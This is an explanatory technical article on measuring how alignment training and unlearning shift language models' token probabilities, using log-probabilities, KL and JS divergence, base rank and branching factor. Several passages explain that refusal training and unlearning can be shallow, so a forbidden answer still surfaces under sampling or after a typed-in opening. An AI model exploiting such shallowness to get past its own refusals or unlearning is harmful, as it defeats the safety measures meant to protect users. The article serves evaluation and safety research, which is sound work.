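# Using log-probabilities instead of sampled outputs to detect shallow behavioural changes in language models

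## Output distributions, sampling and log-probabilities

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A selection rule then picks tokens from those probabilities. Chatbot users see only the picked tokens, and most tests of a model's behaviour rely on them too. A tester who can read the probabilities can also see responses that the model rarely or never produces. This matters most after further training, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or to lose some piece of knowledge, because the usual output may change completely while much of the underlying probability distribution stays the same.

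### From a prompt to probabilities

Software first splits the prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 entries (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). The network then compresses the prompt into one vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector of the same length. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results gives that token's logit, or raw score.

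Logits can take any value, positive or negative. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities, which have to be positive and sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. At $T = 1$ the formula gives the model's own output distribution. A lower temperature stretches the gaps between logits and moves probability towards the favourite; a higher one flattens the distribution. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through the prompt "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four tokens:

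| Next token | Logit | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Temperature never changes how the tokens rank by probability. The zeros in the table come from rounding, because exponentials are always positive and the softmax therefore gives every token a probability above zero. Training can lower an unwanted token's rank but cannot remove the token from the distribution, so testers want to know how far it fell.

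The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability. In the example, at $T = 1$, it is −0.81 for "all" and −2.51 for "that". A log-probability of zero means certainty, and each drop of 2.3 makes a token ten times less likely. Aboulalaâ points out that logits are log-probabilities plus a constant shared by all tokens, so adding 5 to every logit doesn't change any probability. Comparing raw logits between models is therefore not very meaningful, whereas their log-probabilities are on the same scale.

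### From one token to a whole response

To write a response, the model's software picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole response $y_1, \dots, y_m$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln P(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \ln P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

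In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" has probability 0.44, and "the" has probability 0.77 after "all". The pair "all the" therefore has probability 0.34, and the two log-probabilities, −0.81 and −0.26, add up to −1.07. The product shrinks quickly as a text gets longer. A response of 50 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of only about 0.005, so a fair comparison between a long text and a short one needs the average log-probability per token.

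The full distribution over responses is too large to write out. With the 32,000-token vocabulary of Llama 1, an early open model from Meta, there are about 10<sup>225</sup> possible texts of 50 tokens. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) notes that such counts soon exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe. Testers can therefore see only part of the distribution, and they have three main ways to do so.

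Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at every step, so in theory it gives one fixed response per prompt. But the response can still vary on a busy server. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load. It explains that the number of requests the hardware processes together affects the order in which it adds rounded numbers, which slightly changes the logits.

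Greedy decoding also does not always find the likeliest response. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model. Given 50 tokens from its own training data, the model correctly produced the first 36 of the next 50 under greedy decoding. The true 37th token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one, and the text diverged from there. But every later token of the true text ranked first, given the true tokens before it, and the true continuation as a whole was likelier than the greedy one. With sampling from the 40 likeliest tokens at each step, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the true text, even though it would have failed a greedy test of whether it could reproduce the passage.

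Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Plain sampling at $T = 1$ produces some odd text because the many unlikely tokens together hold a noticeable share of the probability. Operators usually lower the temperature or use a top-k rule, which sets the probabilities of all but the k most likely tokens to zero and rescales the rest. Either choice makes rare responses rarer, so how often an answer appears among samples depends on the settings as well as the model.

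To score a given text, the tester supplies a prompt and a fixed continuation and reads off the probability of each token in that continuation, even if the model would have picked a different one. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that this takes a single pass through the network, with no generation. The tester needs access to the probabilities, which anyone with the model's weights has. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that fewer than a quarter of the commercial interfaces they could reach through one large gateway return any log-probabilities.

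### The kinds of training that change the distribution

Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting a network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The optimiser minimises the negative log-probability of the token that actually comes next in the text, so training acts directly on log-probabilities.

Supervised fine-tuning continues training with the same objective on a much smaller set of instructions, each paired with a good response. It raises the probability of those responses and similar ones.

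Alignment training, the usual way to turn a base model into a helpful and harmless assistant, can use supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from feedback, or both. Reinforcement learning from feedback starts with an annotator, usually a person, who compares two continuations of the same prompt and marks the better one. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the prompt is a request for help with embezzling money. The accepted continuation points out that embezzlement is a felony, and the rejected one suggests fake expense reports. Training then makes continuations of the accepted kind more likely than those of the rejected kind, but the rejected text can still have a fair amount of probability.

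Unlearning has a narrower aim. Scholten and colleagues define it as making a model stop answering the questions in a forget set while staying useful on a retain set. Some methods run training in reverse on the forget set to make its texts less likely. Others scramble the model's internal representation of the topic. The natural comparison is with a model retrained without the forget set, though retraining a large model is usually too expensive.

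### Three senses of "shallow"

Researchers call the results of such training shallow or superficial when they suspect that it changed little beyond the model's usual outputs. These terms have at least three meanings, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

A change can be shallow in rank, meaning that training reorders a few of the most likely tokens and leaves the rest of the distribution roughly unchanged. If "Sure" had probability 0.5 and "Sorry" 0.4, and training swaps them, every greedy response may become a refusal even though only 0.1 of the probability has moved. Such changes can occur at any point in a response.

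A change can be shallow in position, meaning that it mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. Once the old opening is in place, by chance or because someone typed it in, the old continuation follows. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) traces this pattern in a model after unlearning. Greedy decoding kept avoiding the digit "1", the first token of a sensitive answer. When sampling produced that digit, the next pieces of the answer, "3" and "years", became much more probable.

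Finally, a change can be shallow in knowledge, meaning that training suppresses a piece of information without removing it from the network. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) calls this "shallow unlearning alignment" and attributes it to neurons that learn, during unlearning, to block the display of the target knowledge. Its preferred test is to fine-tune the model on a small part of the forget set, or on unrelated data, and see whether the knowledge comes back.

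Log-probabilities measure rank and position directly, but they are only indirect evidence of what a model knows. A model may store a fact and still give it a tiny probability on every prompt a tester tries, or it may give a decent probability to a fact it never learned. One test question in the study by Reisizadeh and colleagues asks which bus route will replace route 666 to the Polish town of Hel, and the right answer is 669. A model treated with the unlearning method NPO gave irrelevant text under greedy decoding but produced 669 at least once in 64 samples, which looks like a leak. However, the retrained comparison model also produced 669 within its 64 samples. The answer is presumably easy to guess because it is close to 666, and without the comparison a tester would have mistaken a guess for stored knowledge.

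### What it costs to see a rare answer

Suppose that, after unlearning, a model assigns probability 0.96 to a refusal, 0.02 to the forbidden answer, and 0.02 to all other responses combined. Scholten and colleagues found models like this, which passed greedy-decoding tests of unlearning but leaked the information under sampling.

Greedy decoding returns the refusal every time, however often the tester repeats it. Sampling can reveal the answer, but each draw produces it with probability 0.02, so the probability of seeing it at least once in 100 independent draws is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.87. Scoring the answer takes one pass and gives its log-probability, ln 0.02 = −3.9, compared with −0.04 for the refusal.

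The gap widens as the answer becomes rarer. To see a response of probability $q$ at least once with probability $p$, a tester needs $n \ge \ln(1-p)/\ln(1-q)$ samples, a formula that Hayes and colleagues checked against real draws from a model. For a 95% chance it gives:

| Probability of the answer | Log-probability | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −3.9 | 149 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 299 |
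| 0.001 | −6.9 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | −9.2 | 29,956 |

If an output has a probability of one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 samples from a single prompt to be likely to see it at least once, and one occurrence gives only a rough estimate of its probability. Cooper and colleagues say that reliably estimating a true probability of 0.001 takes about 100,000 samples.

Lowering the temperature makes an unlikely response even harder to find by sampling. Suppose the first token determines the response, with probability 0.96 on the refusal's first token, 0.02 on the answer's and 0.02 on one other. At $T = 0.5$ the softmax squares these probabilities and rescales them, so the answer's probability falls from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 2,300. A tester sampling at this temperature needs roughly 6,900 draws instead of 149. The log-probability of the answer's first token at $T = 1$ is still −3.9.

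Scoring also shows which tokens make an answer unlikely. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.021, 0.98 and 0.97. Their log-probabilities are −3.86, −0.02 and −0.03, so almost all of the total of −3.9 comes from the first token, and the change is shallow in position. If each token instead had a probability of about 0.27, the total would be the same but spread evenly over the answer. Counting how often the full answer is sampled would not distinguish these two models, because both produce it about 2% of the time.

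Unlike sampling, this method requires the tester to know what text to score. If an answer has many possible phrasings, its 0.02 probability is split among them, and any single one may look negligible. Cooper and colleagues calculate that a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two tokens. Scoring a single text works best when the answer has one natural form, such as a name, a number or the letter of a multiple-choice option.

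Even with that limit, a single log-probability in the example is enough to detect the answer hidden by the refusal. Experiments are needed to find out how common such cases are in real models. How much of a change in behaviour is visible only below the top-ranked token depends on the kind of training.

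## How two output distributions are compared

To measure how far training has moved a model, a tester feeds the same text to the original and the trained version and compares the probabilities they give to the next token. There are several ways to turn that comparison into a number, and they can disagree about which of two changes is larger. A vocabulary of four tokens is enough to show why:

| Token | Before training | Sharpened model | Swapped model |
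|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The sharpened model raises the probability of A and divides the probabilities of the other three tokens by five. All four tokens keep their ranks, so greedy decoding still picks A. The swapped model moves only 0.11 of the probability from A to B, but the two were close enough that B now ranks first and greedy decoding picks it instead.

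### Divergences

The most common measure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P, Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This is the average gap between the two models' log-probabilities for a token, with each token weighted by its probability under $P$. It is zero only if the distributions are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For the sharpened model,

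$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{after}, \text{before}) = 0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \frac{1}{5} = 0.37$$

where the second term covers B, C and D together. For the swapped model only A and B contribute, and the result is 0.39 ln(0.39/0.50) + 0.41 ln(0.41/0.30) = 0.03. The change that makes no difference to greedy decoding therefore scores about twelve times as high as the one that alters the output.

The order of the arguments matters because the first distribution supplies the weights. KL(after, before) is large when the trained model gives high probability to tokens that were unlikely under the original, while KL(before, after) is large when the trained model gives almost no probability to tokens that the original used to produce. For the sharpened model, KL(before, after) is 0.51 and KL(after, before) is 0.37. *Generalized Word Shift Graphs* (2020), a paper on comparing word frequencies, points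 out that KL is infinite when the second distribution gives zero probability to an item that the first one contains. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so this happens only when someone has cut off the small probabilities, which is common.

The JS (Jensen–Shannon) divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the midpoint between them:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

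In *Sparse but Critical*, a study from Alibaba's Qwen team of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give three reasons for preferring Jensen-Shannon divergence to KL divergence. It is symmetric, so there is no direction to choose. It cannot exceed ln 2 (about 0.69), so a few extreme positions cannot dominate an average. It also stays defined when one distribution gives a token zero probability, which matters to them because memory limits often prevent testers from retrieving the whole distribution.

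Meng and colleagues, in much of their analysis, treat a position as highly divergent if its JS divergence is above 0.1. The sharpened model is just above that threshold, at 0.102. The swapped model is only at 0.008, even though its top token has changed. Two models can therefore have a low JS divergence at a position and still write different things there.

Total variation is the simplest of the divergences. It is half the sum of the absolute differences, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$, and equals the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This makes it easy to interpret, but it depends only on absolute differences, so a token that falls from 0.51 to 0.5001 contributes as much as one that falls from 0.01 to 0.0001.

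### Ranks and overlaps

Rank measures use only the order of the probabilities, not their size. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, introduced the base rank to study what alignment training does. They had an aligned model answer a question by greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and sorted the vocabulary by the base model's probabilities. The base rank is the place in that list of the token the aligned model chose. A position is "unshifted" if its base rank is 1, "marginal" if it is 2 or 3, and "shifted" if it is above 3.

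The method needs only the aligned model's greedily decoded text, not its probabilities. A tester could therefore apply it to a model behind a closed API if the base model is open and uses the same tokens.

A token's rank under the base model does not show how close its probability is to the top token's. Lin and colleagues describe marginal tokens as still likely to come up when sampling from the base model, which is true of a second-ranked token with probability 0.3. But if the base model gives its top token a probability of 0.98, the second-ranked token has at most 0.02. Lin and colleagues also report the probability that the base model gives to the aligned model's token (the base probability), which distinguishes these two cases.

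Top-k overlap is the number of tokens that are among the k most likely in both models, divided by k. With k = 1, it is 1 if the models have the same top token and 0 otherwise. Averaged over many positions, this gives the rate at which the two models choose the same token under greedy decoding, given the same preceding text. A low overlap at k = 1 with a high overlap at k = 2 or 3 suggests that training has mostly reordered the original model's most likely tokens. The measure does not depend on the order of tokens within the top k, and it is always close to 1 when k is large enough.

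### Entropy and the branching factor

Entropy describes the spread of a single distribution:

$$H(P) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The exponential of the entropy is easier to interpret. It gives the effective number of options, meaning that a fair die with that many sides would be equally hard to predict. In the example, the original model has an effective 3.1 tokens to choose from, the sharpened model has 1.5, and the swapped model has 3.2.

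Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, extend this to whole responses with the branching factor, which they use to study how alignment narrows a model's output. For a prompt $x$ and responses $Y$ of $N$ tokens it is

$$B(x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N} H(Y_1,\dots,Y_N \mid x)\right)$$

or roughly the number of plausible next tokens at an average step. The exact entropy would require a sum over every possible response, so they draw 50 responses per prompt and estimate it. For short responses they calculate the entropy at each step. For long ones they use the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, which comes very close to the average entropy as a response gets longer.

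Neither entropy nor the branching factor depends on which tokens hold which probabilities. If A and B swapped probabilities, the entropy would stay the same but the greedy choice would change. Yang and colleagues caution that the branching factor counts two phrasings of the same answer as separate branches. It also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so they compare models from different families only by the ratio of the base model's branching factor to the aligned model's. Their estimates are lower bounds because a limited number of samples misses rare branches, and the estimates kept rising as they increased the number of samples from 4 to 64.

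For the four-token example, the measures give:

| Measure | Sharpened model | Swapped model |
|---|---|---|
| KL(after, before) | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| KL(before, after) | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| JS divergence | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Base rank of the new top token | 1 | 2 |
| Top-1 overlap | 1 | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 1 |
| Effective number of tokens (3.1 before) | 1.5 | 3.2 |

### Small averages and rare answers

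All the divergences are sums weighted by probability, so rare tokens contribute little to them. Suppose an answer had probability 0.01 before training and 0.0001 afterwards, with every other token's probability scaled up by 1%. KL(after, before) is then 0.0095, KL(before, after) is 0.036, and the JS divergence is 0.003. Yet the answer has become 100 times rarer, and a tester would need about 30,000 samples to be likely to see it, up from about 300.

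KL(after, before) was already close to its limit, because removing the answer completely would have raised it only to −ln 0.99, or 0.01005. KL(before, after) has no upper limit and rises by about 0.023 with each further tenfold fall in the answer's probability. It is therefore better for detecting suppression, although a tester who cares about one particular answer should just report that answer's log-probability, which fell from −4.6 to −9.2.

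Averaging over many positions hides even more, because large changes at a few positions barely affect the mean. The llama.cpp documentation page *Perplexity* gives an example. llama.cpp runs language models on ordinary computers, often in quantized form, with the weights stored at lower precision to save memory. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, a roughly 4-bit version of the open model Llama 3 8B had a mean KL divergence of 0.031 from the 16-bit original, about the same as the swapped model in the earlier example. The two versions had the same top token at 92% of positions, and the median change in the probability of the correct next token was close to zero. But at one position in a thousand that probability fell by 56 percentage points or more, and the largest fall was almost 99 points. Anyone looking for rare behaviour therefore needs the percentiles that llama.cpp prints alongside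 the mean.

### From one position to a whole response

The KL divergence between two models' complete responses has the same formula, summed over all possible texts. There are infinitely many possible texts, so testers have to estimate the divergence. The simplest way is to sample responses from the first model, compute each response's log-probability under both models and average the differences (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*).

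This estimate is right on average but very noisy, and it can be negative even though the true value never is. For the sharpened model, a draw of A contributes +0.59 and a draw of any other token contributes −1.61, so a tester who drew one A and one B would get −0.51 instead of 0.37.

A better method uses the fact that the divergence between whole texts splits into a sum over positions. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) and Meng and colleagues both derive it:

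$$\mathrm{KL}(P, Q) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid y_{<t}),\, Q(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$, and the average runs over texts drawn from the first model. Amini and colleagues therefore sample responses as before, but at each position they calculate the exact KL over the whole vocabulary instead of using only the drawn token. They prove that this estimate is also right on average and never noisier than the simple one. A popular alternative adds a correction that prevents any draw from giving a negative estimate, but they found that its variance can be unbounded.

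Comparing distributions over the whole vocabulary takes little extra computation, since the network already produces all the probabilities, but it requires access to them. It can also take a lot of storage. According to llama.cpp's documentation, the saved logits for its Wikipedia test take up 37 GiB for Llama 3.

### Whose text the models score

The formula above takes the preceding text from the first model, so the direction of a KL divergence also determines which model's responses to use. KL(after, before) uses the trained model's responses, and KL(before, after) uses the original model's. Token-level divergences on other text are still informative, but their sum is no longer the divergence between the two models' responses.

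Many studies score text written by the trained model. Lin and colleagues use its greedy answers, and Meng and colleagues sample 32 responses per problem from the model after reinforcement learning. Scoring this text shows how much the original model would have to change to write what the trained model writes, but it shows very little about responses that the trained model has stopped giving. If training has turned an answer into a refusal, scoring the original model's text shows whether the trained model would still continue the old answer once it had begun, because that text includes the answer's second and third tokens, which the refusal lacks.

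A fixed reference text puts every model on the same footing. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, scored 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large public text collection. Each model gets a list of 10,000 log-probabilities, one per passage, and the squared distance between two such lists, after centring, gives an estimate of the KL divergence. Because the method uses only one number per passage, it works even for models with different vocabularies. The median results, in bits per byte of text, were:

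| Comparison | Median KL (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Base model and its fine-tuned version | 0.40 |
| Model and its 8-bit version | 0.44 |
| Model and its 4-bit version | 0.49 |
| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two random models of any type | 2.2 |

Rounding the weights moved models about as far as fine-tuning did, although only fine-tuning is meant to change behaviour. So the size of a divergence on general text is weak evidence of what kind of change produced it. The Pile passages probably also contain few of the situations that fine-tuning targets, such as a user's request followed by an assistant's reply. Kishino and colleagues checked that other random samples from the Pile gave consistent results, but they did not test text from other domains.

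These values are hard to carry over to another set-up. llama.cpp reports a mean KL of 0.0014 nats per token for its 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B. Kishino and colleagues' 0.44 bits per byte is 0.30 nats per byte, more than 200 times as much, and the gap per token is even larger because a token usually covers several bytes. The two measurements differ in models, text, rounding method and estimator, and it isn't clear how much each contributes. The text alone can matter a good deal. In *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark*, localbench attributes its unusually high KL values to its test material, which includes code, chats and documents of up to about 30,000 tokens rather than short Wikipedia passages.

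The choice of prompts also affects what a divergence can predict. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measured KL on the new task a model was learning and found that it tracked how much the model lost of its older abilities. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an R² of 0.96 for this relationship, even though the measurement uses no data from the older tasks. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which estimated KL(before, after) from 100 evaluation examples, found a correlation of only 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27) across its models, methods and datasets. A larger KL did not always go with more forgetting, so a KL value alone is a doubtful guide to what a model has lost.

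### Cutting off the tail

Testers often work with only part of the distribution because an API returns a short list, storage is limited, or they want to match the sampling settings. They can use the top-k rule already described for sampling, or a top-p cut. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) defines a top-p cut as keeping the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescaling those probabilities as the top-k rule does.

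Cutting low-probability tokens can raise or lower the measured divergence. Keeping only the top two tokens of the original and the sharpened model lowers KL(after, before) from 0.37 to 0.27. With a top-p cut at 0.7, the original keeps A and B but the sharpened model keeps only A, so KL(before, after) becomes infinite and the JS divergence rises from 0.10 to 0.15. The cut usually removes a rare answer from both distributions. In the earlier example, where an answer became 100 times rarer, the probabilities of the remaining tokens all grew by the same factor, so the divergence after the cut and rescaling would normally be exactly zero.

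Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, studied the same problem in distillation, where a small model learns to copy the probabilities of a larger one. They prove that a top-k list gives a biased estimate of the larger model's probabilities, because it scales up the top tokens and omits the tail. One partial remedy is a "ghost token" that holds all the leftover probability. For the sharpened model, this restores the KL divergence to exactly 0.37 because C and D shrank by the same factor, but it would not reveal probability moving between C and D. In Anshumann and colleagues' experiments with 50 stored tokens, the plain list closed 5% of the gap between ordinary training and copying the full distribution, and the ghost token raised this to 59%. They attribute the remaining gap to missing information about individual tokens in the tail.

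localbench takes another approach. It compares the top 40 tokens from each model and gives any token missing from one list a stand-in value, about a seventh of the probability of the least likely token on that list. Its reasoning is that tokens outside the top 40 hold negligible probability. That is reasonable for an average over 250,000 tokens, but a forbidden answer with a probability of 0.0001 may well be outside both lists.

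Meng and colleagues sampled competition maths solutions with a top-p cut at 0.7 and calculated JS divergence on distributions with the same cut, so that the comparison would reflect what the models can produce in use. They repeated the calculation on estimated full distributions and also sampled with cuts at 0.8 and 0.9. Each time, the large majority of positions still had a divergence near zero. This is good evidence that the cut did not create their main result. The checks are less informative about rare tokens, because these barely affect JS divergence even when the distribution is complete.

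### Averages and positions

A single average also does not show where in a response the change occurred. If a 100-token response has a KL divergence of 0.37 at its first token and zero everywhere else, the mean is 0.0037. A response with a divergence of 0.0037 at every token has the same mean, but only the first change is shallow in position. Yang and colleagues give a similar example, in which two models both have a branching factor of 2. One chooses evenly between two tokens at each of two steps, while the other chooses evenly among four tokens at the first step and has only one option at the second.

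Differences between two output distributions can be reported by token position, which can be counted in two ways. Lin and colleagues plot KL, base rank and base probability against the number of tokens since the start of the response. Meng and colleagues divide each token's position by the length of its response, which lines up the endings of long and short solutions. On that scale, the first 1% of a 4,000-token solution is 40 tokens, so a change confined to the first three or four tokens would be hard to see. Meng and colleagues also plot percentile bands around the average, which are wide because individual responses have isolated peaks at many different positions.

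The right measure depends on the tester's access and the kind of change. The last row of the table is the log-probability of a chosen answer, which comes from the scoring method described earlier. No row covers changes that are shallow in knowledge.

| Measure | Access needed | Shallow change it can reveal | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(after, before) | Both models' probabilities on the trained model's text | In position, if high values occur only at the start | Answers that training suppressed |
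| KL(before, after) | Both models' probabilities on the original model's text | In position, where the trained model departs from old responses | Answers that were already rare |
| JS divergence | Both distributions, whole or cut | In position, if most values are near zero | Rare tokens; close swaps at the top |
| Total variation | Both distributions, nearly whole | In rank, if a new top token comes with a small value | Large relative changes in rare tokens |
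| Base rank | The trained model's text and the original model's ranking | In rank, if the new token was already near the top | Size of the gaps between ranks |
| Top-k overlap | The k likeliest tokens from both models | In rank, if the candidates are the same in a new order | Probabilities and everything below rank k |
| Entropy, branching factor | Each model's probabilities on its own samples | None directly; shows a narrowing of the output | Which tokens gained or lost |
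| Log-probability of a chosen answer | Both models' scores for that text | In position, if only the first tokens became unlikely | Answers nobody thought to score |

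## How far assistant training moves token probabilities

Researchers have applied these measures most often to the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The two models write very different text from the same prompt, but at most positions in the assistant's answer, the base model ranks the assistant's token first. Lin and colleagues showed this in 2023 using the base rank, and later studies have extended the result and found effects that ranks don't show.

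### The token-shift experiment

The experiment used 1,000 instructions from nine existing datasets. Llama-2-Chat 7B, the assistant version of Meta's open model Llama 2, answered each one using greedy decoding. Lin and colleagues then found the base rank of every token in these answers, which is its place in the base model's ordering.

The assistant's token ranked first for the base model at 77.7% of positions (unshifted), second or third at 14.5% (marginal), and lower at 7.8% (shifted). Lin and colleagues put the shifted share at 5% to 7% for three pairs of 7B models (Llama 2 with Llama-2-Chat, Llama 2 with Vicuna, and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct), slightly below the 7.8% that their own average implies. Only Llama-2-Chat had gone through reinforcement learning from feedback, so the training method seems to have made little difference to this share.

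Most of the shifted tokens set the tone or structure of an answer. Some open it politely ("Thank", "Hello", "glad"), some introduce a list ("Here", "including"), and others belong to warnings and refusals ("However", "sorry", "cannot"). Most tokens that state facts are unshifted. In an answer about dogs, for example, the base model's first choices included "Chihuahua" and most of the details about the breed's size.

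The two models' predictions also became more alike as the answer went on. The KL divergence between them fell, and the probability the base model gave the assistant's tokens rose close to 1 near the end. Lin and colleagues took these results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the view that a model's knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining and that alignment training mainly teaches a style.

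However, the base model reads the assistant's previous words at every position, so each shifted token makes the next ones easier to predict. The base model could answer the dog question fluently after "Thank you for asking! The", but "Thank" was a typical shifted token. Without such an opening, base models often repeat the question or make up new ones. The 77.7% measures agreement given the assistant's text, so it is weak evidence of how often the base model would write such an answer unaided.

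### Where the base model is uncertain

The base model's uncertainty predicts fairly well where the assistant will differ from it. In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) repeated the analysis on Llama-2 70B, Gemma-2 27B and OLMo 7B, using 200 prompts each from GSM8K (school maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and the instructions from the earlier experiment. For Llama-2 70B on the maths problems, the base model and assistant chose different tokens at over 90% of the positions where the base model's top token had a probability below 0.1. That probability was below 0.5 at more than 80% of the shifted positions, but at only 11% of all positions. If about 7% of positions were shifted, as in the 2023 experiment, roughly half of the positions below 0.5 would be shifted.

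Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. If no token has a probability above 0.1, at least ten tokens share the total, and several may be nearly tied. Moving a few hundredths of probability can then make the fifth-ranked token the most likely, and the position counts as shifted. Where the base model gives its top token a probability of 0.95, training has to move far more probability before the position counts as shifted.

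Fei and colleagues then tested whether changing these few positions was enough to make a base model act like an assistant. They let a large base model write until its top token's probability fell below a threshold (0.3 or 0.4, depending on the model), inserted one word from a much smaller assistant, and let the base model continue. The small assistant supplied about a tenth of the tokens. The average scores over 11 benchmarks were:

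| Family (large and small model) | Large base | Small assistant | Large assistant | Large base with nudging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B, 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemma-2 (27B, 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 74.4 | 70.3 |
| OLMo (7B, 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 40.8 |

Some of the gain probably comes from the small assistant's own ability, because it steps in where the base model is uncertain about the next token. The 2B Gemma assistant alone solved 63.8% of the school maths problems, compared with 74.6% for the combination. But the assistant's ability can't explain the result on a task that involves joining the last letters of several words. The 27B base model got 6.7% of these right, the 2B assistant got 4.7%, and the combination got 86%.

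### Shift counts after other kinds of training

The share of shifted positions is a poor guide to what a model has learned. *ADEPT* (2025) presents a way to teach a model a new subject by adding a few layers and training only those. An appendix applies the same three classes to models trained further on medical or mathematical text, where the aim is to add knowledge rather than manners. The models answered MMLU questions:

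| Further training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all weights | 75.6% | 18.8% | 5.6% |
| Medicine, added layers only | 88.8% | 9.0% | 2.2% |
| Maths, all weights | 85.5% | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| Maths, added layers only | 91.5% | 7.3% | 1.2% |

Training all the weights on medicine shifted 5.6% of positions, about the same share as turning Llama 2 or Mistral into an assistant. The comparison is rough because the models and prompts differ, but it means that a shift in 5% to 7% of positions does not show that only style changed. The shifted tokens are more informative than their share. With the added layers, they included "diagnosis", "arthritis" and "tumor", while training all the weights shifted a mixed set with no clear subject.

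Fine-tuning on worked solutions can move ranks much further. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the base version of Qwen3 14B on maths solutions written by a larger model. In one version, the tokens the fine-tuned model chose had moved by 10.6 ranks on average. The KL divergence from the base model was 0.372 on maths problems and 0.283 on IFEval, an instruction-following test unrelated to maths.

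The maths training also affected ordinary writing. When asked for a resignation email, a fine-tuned model wrote a response in which 158 tokens had changed rank, including "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively". Such counts grow with the length of the response, so they are hard to compare between models. Reinforcement learning on the same problems changed ranks by only 0.98 on average. In *Sparse but Critical*, the tokens that reinforcement learning raised to the top were usually already among the base model's top three.

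### The spread of probability

Ranks along one greedy answer don't show how much probability the other candidates hold. The sharpened model in the earlier four-token example ranked every token in the same order but had half as many effective options. Yang and colleagues found that assistant training has a similar effect on real models.

"How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon" compared base and aligned models, mainly from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories, sampling at $T = 1$ with top-p 0.9. Alignment cut the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, to between a half and a fifth of its base-model value overall. At the start of a response the reduction could reach a factor of ten, from about 12 tokens to 1.2. In the Llama models, alignment mattered more than model size, model generation or prompt detail.

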